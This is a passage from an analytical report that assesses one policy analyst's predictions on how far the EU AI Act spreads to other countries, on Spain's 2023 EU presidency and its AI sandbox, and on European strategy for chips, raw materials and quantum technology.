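| Vietnam | General AI law in force since March 2026 | Similar risk categories |
| South Korea | General AI law in force since January 2026 | Similar ideas, much lighter duties |
| Peru | Two AI laws | Similar model, doubtful enforcement |
| Brazil | Bill through the Senate in late 2024, still pending in May 2026 | Similar risk levels, but diluted |
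| Canada | Bill dead | Would have been similar |
| United Kingdom | No general law by May 2026 | Separate guidance for each sector |
| Japan | Law to promote AI, without penalties | Mostly voluntary |
| Switzerland | Targeted changes to existing laws | Rejected the EU model |

Vietnam is the clearest case of copying, and the law firm Baker McKenzie calls its law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". South Korea is a weaker case. Its law sets duties for high-risk systems and applies to foreign companies, according to Moore, a lawyer at Cooley. But developers do not need an outside audit before launch, and the largest fine is about €21,000, compared with up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover under the AI Act.

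Arnal and Jorge Ricart were less accurate about where the EU would keep its influence. They expected it to have an advantage among democracies, and cited the countries with EU data adequacy decisions as evidence. Yet Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, all on their list, chose lighter approaches, and Canada's AI bill failed. Vietnam, a one-party state, followed the EU more closely than any of them.

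China has not passed the general AI law they expected. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes China regulating in small steps up to early 2026, including an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. But they were right that China would regulate AI without adopting the European model. Companies there must register their AI models with the government and follow strict rules on content.

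The paper also leaves out some of the reasons for the weaker effect. CEPA's article cites the Act's complexity and the cost of compliance before a product goes on sale. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many governments now want control over their own data and AI models trained on their own languages. These governments have less reason to adopt another region's rules, even if they share its values.

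### Companies and the United States

Some companies outside the EU cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, but they are a small share of those studied. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, 13% of which have a formal AI governance framework. Of those with a framework, 53% refer to the Act, and 47% of the companies that cite it have their headquarters outside the EU. These figures imply roughly 100 non-EU companies, or about 3% of the sample.

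Many of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures probably sell in Europe and have to obey it anyway, and a mention does not show that a company changed its products elsewhere. The study is better evidence that the Act reaches foreign companies than that they choose to apply it worldwide. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice, but they too want to keep access to the European market.

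US federal policy has moved further from the EU's since 2023. In her interview, Bradford cited President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that Washington was moving closer to the European view, but warned that the next election could change this. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, his administration urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach, according to Axios (2026).

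The United States still has other kinds of rules. California, for example, requires chatbot operators to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Axios that state laws and court cases were producing many of the same safeguards as EU rules. That may be true, but those safeguards were not necessarily copied from the EU.

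Congress has not decided whether to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a bill that would do so for three years. After the November midterms, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard and closer ties with Europe were possible, but expected the patchwork of state laws to remain.

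The fragmentation that Arnal and Jorge Ricart feared has also reached international forums, though minilateral deals are not the main cause. The largest disagreement is now over whether universal bodies should govern AI at all. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that safety campaigners found too generic to protect the public. The head of the US delegation said his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The UN has set up a 40-member expert panel, and China wants the UN's telecommunications agency to lead on AI standards.

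### What the EU's own delay means

Postponing the high-risk duties could further reduce the EU's influence. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, warned in January that a delay would weaken the Brussels effect. South Korea and Vietnam already have general AI laws in force, while the EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so the EU has lost some of the advantage of moving first.

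But the delay cannot explain most of the earlier decisions. South Korea passed its lighter law in December 2024, almost a year before the Commission proposed to amend the Act. Andrea Renda of CEPS said in Funcas' *Europe's AI moment* (2025), also before that proposal, that many countries had been giving up on regulating AI while the EU was still working on its law. Renda thought US deregulation might still help the EU, because some companies and investors would prefer more stable rules. The EU has made that stability harder to promise by changing the timetable days before the first high-risk duties were due.

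## What did she want from Spain's 2023 EU presidency and from European technology investment?

Jorge Ricart wanted Spain to use its presidency of the Council to build coalitions on digital policy. On investment, she wanted the EU and its governments to decide which technologies mattered most, and to check whether public money was producing results.

### The presidency and the AI Act

Spain made open strategic autonomy one of the four priorities of its presidency, according to Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy. It also wanted to rebuild European industry. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council wants to boost re-industrialisation* reports that Spain planned to begin by identifying the industries with the greatest effect on society and the economy, such as cars, medicines and food.

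The presidency's most prominent digital task was to finish the negotiations on the AI Act, which ended in a deal in December 2023. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation later wrote, in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), that the presidency had "decisively pushed" for the law's adoption, though the ministry was praising its own government.

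In 2023, Jorge Ricart spoke as an Elcano analyst at the summit of Gaia-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure. Her slides, *Spain's Geopolitical Positioning and Data Strategy* (Jorge Ricart, 2023), describe Spain as a "coalition magnet" within the EU and a "connectivity bridge" to North America, Latin America and Africa. They also present Spain as an example of how to spread data businesses across a country instead of concentrating them in one place.

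The claim about Spain as a bridge is easier to support than the one about a coalition. In 2021 she pointed out that Google's Grace Hopper submarine cable would enter Europe through Spain. A cable brings traffic and perhaps data centres, but it does not give Spain more say over data rules. The only support for the coalition claim in the slides is that Spain was exploring joint digital infrastructure with other member states.

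Elcano, DIGITALEUROPE and Adigital had already held two workshops with officials, experts and companies on the AI Act and the Data Act in May and June 2023. The Data Act sets rules for sharing data, including data from connected products. Adigital's *Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish Presidency* (2023) gives the workshops' conclusions, which Elcano published in Spanish that November as *Políticas principales de digitalización durante la presidencia española* (2023). Neither version names an author, so the views belong to the three organisations, two of which represent industry. Elcano also published ten principles for the presidency in July, but its *Digital Agenda for Europe* lists the institute as their author.

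The workshop organisers wanted an "ambitious and balanced compromise" on AI. They asked negotiators to spare young companies disproportionate responsibilities and to avoid weakening large companies' capacity to innovate. On the Data Act they were more specific and raised four points:

- which data the law covered
- how to prevent misuse
- how to compensate companies that had paid to collect the data
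- when governments could demand it

They did not name any provision of the AI Act that negotiators should change, so it is hard to say whether the December deal gave them what they wanted.

### Spain's AI agency and its sandbox

The government approved AESIA's statute in August 2023, during the presidency, through *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023). AESIA is one of Spain's market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. It also publishes guidance for companies.

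In the regulatory sandbox, companies volunteer an AI system and work with experts to test it against the Act's high-risk requirements. At the time of the workshops, the Spanish government wanted to make sandboxes available to every member state. Spain launched its own in April 2025 (AESIA, 2025), later than the presidency's publicity might have suggested. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) closed it on 12 June 2026, when 11 systems had completed the programme.

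Its most useful product for other companies is a set of 16 guides, which Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) announced that December. The guides are not binding, as Valín notes in *New AESIA Guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act*, but they could help meet the need Jorge Ricart described in 2024 for the law to be applied consistently. AESIA planned to revise them once the EU had amended the Act. Eleven volunteers are too few to show what the Act will cost companies in general.

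### Dependence on chips, lithium and data

Jorge Ricart was already concerned about dependence on other countries before the presidency. In 2021 she cited the EU's first foresight report, which found that the EU made only 10% of the world's advanced data-processing components, particularly microprocessors. The report also found that the EU would need 18 times more lithium by 2030 and 60 times more by 2050 to meet its goals.

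These figures show large gaps between what Europe makes and what it needs, but they don't show which gaps are dangerous, because that depends partly on the supplier. *Resilient EU2030*, a report the presidency published in September 2023, put Chile's share of EU lithium imports at 79% and China's share of magnesium imports at 97%. Chile had concluded a trade agreement with the EU in December 2022 that improved EU access to Chilean raw materials. A lithium shortage would still hurt Europe, but Chile has less reason than China to withhold supplies for political ends.

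She discussed data in similar terms in *Why data is a major geopolitical factor*, a July 2023 Elcano Royal Institute analysis of the EU's Data Strategy. She wrote that governments were competing both to collect and to use data, and that the world was splitting between China's state control, Europe's regulation and the more liberal US approach. She thought Europe paid too much attention to regulation and should also use coalitions and technology diplomacy. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es, summarised the analysis.

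Her recommendations were tougher than those of the workshops. She wanted the EU to consider sanctions or conditions for partner countries that violate its main principles, and to map the risks of working with some of them. She also suggested stricter public tenders when a supplier might transfer sensitive data abroad. Member states would have to apply export controls consistently. This was difficult because they disagreed about how far data belonged in foreign policy. The few technology ambassadors in the EU mostly dealt with business and research.

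She criticises governments that force companies to store data at home, but a strict enough tender could force a foreign cloud provider to do the same. A rule limited to hospital or defence records would be easy to defend. She does not say which data she would include, and a broad definition would bring Europe closer to the policies she objects to.

### What counts as a critical technology?

A government that wants to reduce its dependence needs to know which technologies it cannot do without. In *Critical Technologies and Industrial Capabilities* (Jorge-Ricart, 2022), she found that Spain had no clear definition of "critical technology". Its 2021 National Security Strategy used the term only once. The industrial policy plan did not define it either, and the board that controls exports of military and dual-use goods had a mandate to identify only chemical, biological and nuclear technologies.

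The exception was Spain's system for screening foreign investment, which used an EU list that included AI, robotics, semiconductors and quantum technology. So officials could stop a foreign buyer from taking over a company in one of these fields, but they had no agreed list of fields to fund.

She recommended that Spain map its capabilities and decide which technologies to prioritise. Its strengths included raw materials, as it supplied all the strontium that the EU sourced from its own members and 6% of the EU's silicon metal, which chipmakers use. Two years later she was still asking for a map, this time one that ministries, companies and civil society would draw up together. That month she also co-wrote *Hacia una nueva política industrial de España en la Unión Europea* (Saz-Carranza, Moscoso del Prado and colleagues, 2024), which argued that Spain should align its industrial policies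 with European strategies.

### Older chips first

Her most detailed work on a single technology is a paper on semiconductors, *Policies and tools for strengthening the European semiconductor ecosystem* (Arnal, García and Jorge, 2023). It starts from the fall in Europe's share of chip manufacturing, from 25% in 2000 to 8% in 2022. The EU wanted to raise that share to 20% by 2030 and to make the most advanced chips, those below 5 nanometres.

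The paper argued that Europe should secure the chips its own factories use before spending enormous sums on the most advanced ones. Cars mostly use older designs, called legacy chips, and most of the car industry's future demand would be for chips above 90 nanometres. Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung, AMD and Nvidia, none of them EU companies, accounted for 90% of demand for 5-nanometre chips in 2021.

They also criticised how Europe was paying for its plans. The EU had €6.2 billion for research, design and pilot production, but it relied on member states to mobilise most of the €42 billion it expected. Those governments were competing for the same investors, and countries with healthier budgets could outbid the rest. Germany was offering Intel nearly €10 billion towards a factory in Magdeburg, and Spain had a €12 billion plan even though it had so far been a secondary player.

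The paper proposed that the Commission divide the work among member states according to their existing strengths, with common EU funding. The economic case is good because no country can host the whole supply chain. The politics would be much harder, since a government that received chip testing would have to accept that its neighbour got the factory. The paper does not explain how to persuade a government to accept this.

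Their advice on chip design has a different weakness. They wanted Europe to develop RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone can use without paying for a licence, without cooperating with the Russian and Chinese developers who also use it. But those developers could also use any improvements that Europe published openly.

### Where the money went

By June 2024 Jorge Ricart was concerned that the EU promised more than it funded. Her main example was STEP, the EU's platform for investment in strategic technologies. The Commission had asked for €10 billion in June 2023, but within months the amount had fallen to €1.5 billion. STEP also directs money from existing EU programmes to the same technologies, so it can support more than €1.5 billion of investment. But that money is taken from other uses, and governments had clearly been unwilling to add much.

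She also compared public investment in quantum technology, using figures for 2022.

| Region | Public investment announced |
|---|---|
| China | $15.3 billion |
| EU | $7.2 billion |
| United States | $1.9 billion |
| Japan | $1.8 billion |

Yet ten of the world's 15 largest quantum computing companies were American, and only one, from France, was European. She wanted the EU to find out why more public money had not attracted more private investment.

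It is a good question, because the United States had most of the large companies with about a quarter as much public funding as the EU, but we can't answer it from the figures. A ranking by size favours countries where young companies can raise a lot of capital, and research funding may take many years to produce a business. Missing suppliers may also matter, since *Resilient EU2030* found that Europe made none of the superconducting magnets and high-resolution cameras that the industry needs.

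Jorge Ricart also asked the EU to help small companies compete with large ones, whereas the workshop organisers had defended both. Since 2018 the Commission had approved ten Important Projects of Common European Interest, in which several governments subsidise companies working on the same technology. Only 20% of the participating companies were small or medium-sized. Nine of the ten projects supported research or early industrial use, and she wanted more of that research to reach the market.

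Her chips paper suggests that slow approval is one reason for the low share. Governments began negotiating the second microelectronics project in early 2021, and the Commission did not approve it until June 2023, a delay in which a start-up can run out of money. Still, the 20% is a share of companies, not of subsidies, and it leaves out small suppliers that sell to the participants.

### The three classes of technology

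To decide what to fund, she turned to *Resilient EU2030* (2023), by Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy. The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, presented the report on 15 September 2023, before a summit of European leaders in Granada, according to Agence Europe's *Industrial capacity, EU must focus its efforts on strategic sectors*. About 250 experts and officials from all 27 member states contributed, but the presidency alone was responsible for its proposals. The report advises the EU to expand production where at least one of three conditions applies:

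- The EU already has a competitive edge.
- It could become a frontrunner.
- It needs adequate capacity of its own for economic security.

Jorge Ricart describes the last class more narrowly than the report does, as technologies in which Europe cannot lead but needs a minimum supply in case of a crisis. The report's definition does not require that Europe be unable to lead. Her version is more useful to a finance ministry because it implies that Europe can stop paying for more once it has enough for an emergency.

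She does not apply the classes to chips in her article, but her earlier paper contains enough information to try.

| Part of the chip industry | Europe's position in 2023 | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | The Dutch company ASML leads the world | Competitive edge |
| Measuring and quality-control equipment | Optical companies such as Zeiss could expand | Possible frontrunner |
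| Legacy chips | European carmakers depend on them | Minimum capacity |
| Chips of 2 nanometres and below | No European production | Disputed |

The classes work well for the first three rows. For the most advanced chips, the presidency wanted the EU to begin building capacity, while Arnal and colleagues, writing a month later, wanted it to wait. Both could appeal to economic security, so the classes do not settle the disagreement. Settling it requires judging which shortage would do more damage and how much it would cost to prevent.

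### Can a ranking guide spending?

A ranking can at least help governments choose what kind of support to give. It makes sense to help a leading company expand, to fund research where Europe might catch up, and to pay for reserves or spare capacity where Europe needs only a minimum. Each class also needs its own test of success, because a factory for emergencies may be worth the money even if it never wins a large share of the market.

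It is less helpful in deciding what to leave out. The report's table contains 20 goods and technologies, from AI and solar panels to medicines and protein for animal feed. Almost any industry can claim that it might become a frontrunner, and governments have an interest in agreeing when the company is domestic. Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy also warned against choosing locations only by economies of scale or existing capabilities. The chips paper's approach would rely more on existing strengths, which would probably favour countries that already have factories.

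Rankings also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* argues that the AI boom and geopolitical change have made the EU's 20% target unattainable and arguably misguided. It recommends that Europe strengthen the parts of the supply chain that others cannot do without, which favours ASML's machines over new factories of any kind. But GLOBSEC's *Crystal Focus* finds that European industry still relies more on legacy chips than on the most advanced ones, and recommends more support for legacy chips. The 2023 advice therefore still suits carmakers, but it offers little to a European company that needs advanced chips to train AI models.

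Relying on ASML has its own problem, which the chips paper had already described. The United States negotiated limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China directly with the Dutch government, and the EU played no part. One member state therefore controls Europe's best source of leverage.

Later developments in the large chip projects give her side some support. Intel abandoned its Magdeburg factory in 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three European companies have gone ahead with building a plant in Dresden, where they plan to make chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, largely for cars and industry. Those are older designs, though more advanced than the ones the paper referred to. Intel also had serious financial problems, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether Europe should make advanced chips.

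The funding rules may also change soon. A June 2026 proposal for a second Chips Act, accompanied by the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), would repeal the one that Arnal, García and Jorge Ricart assessed.
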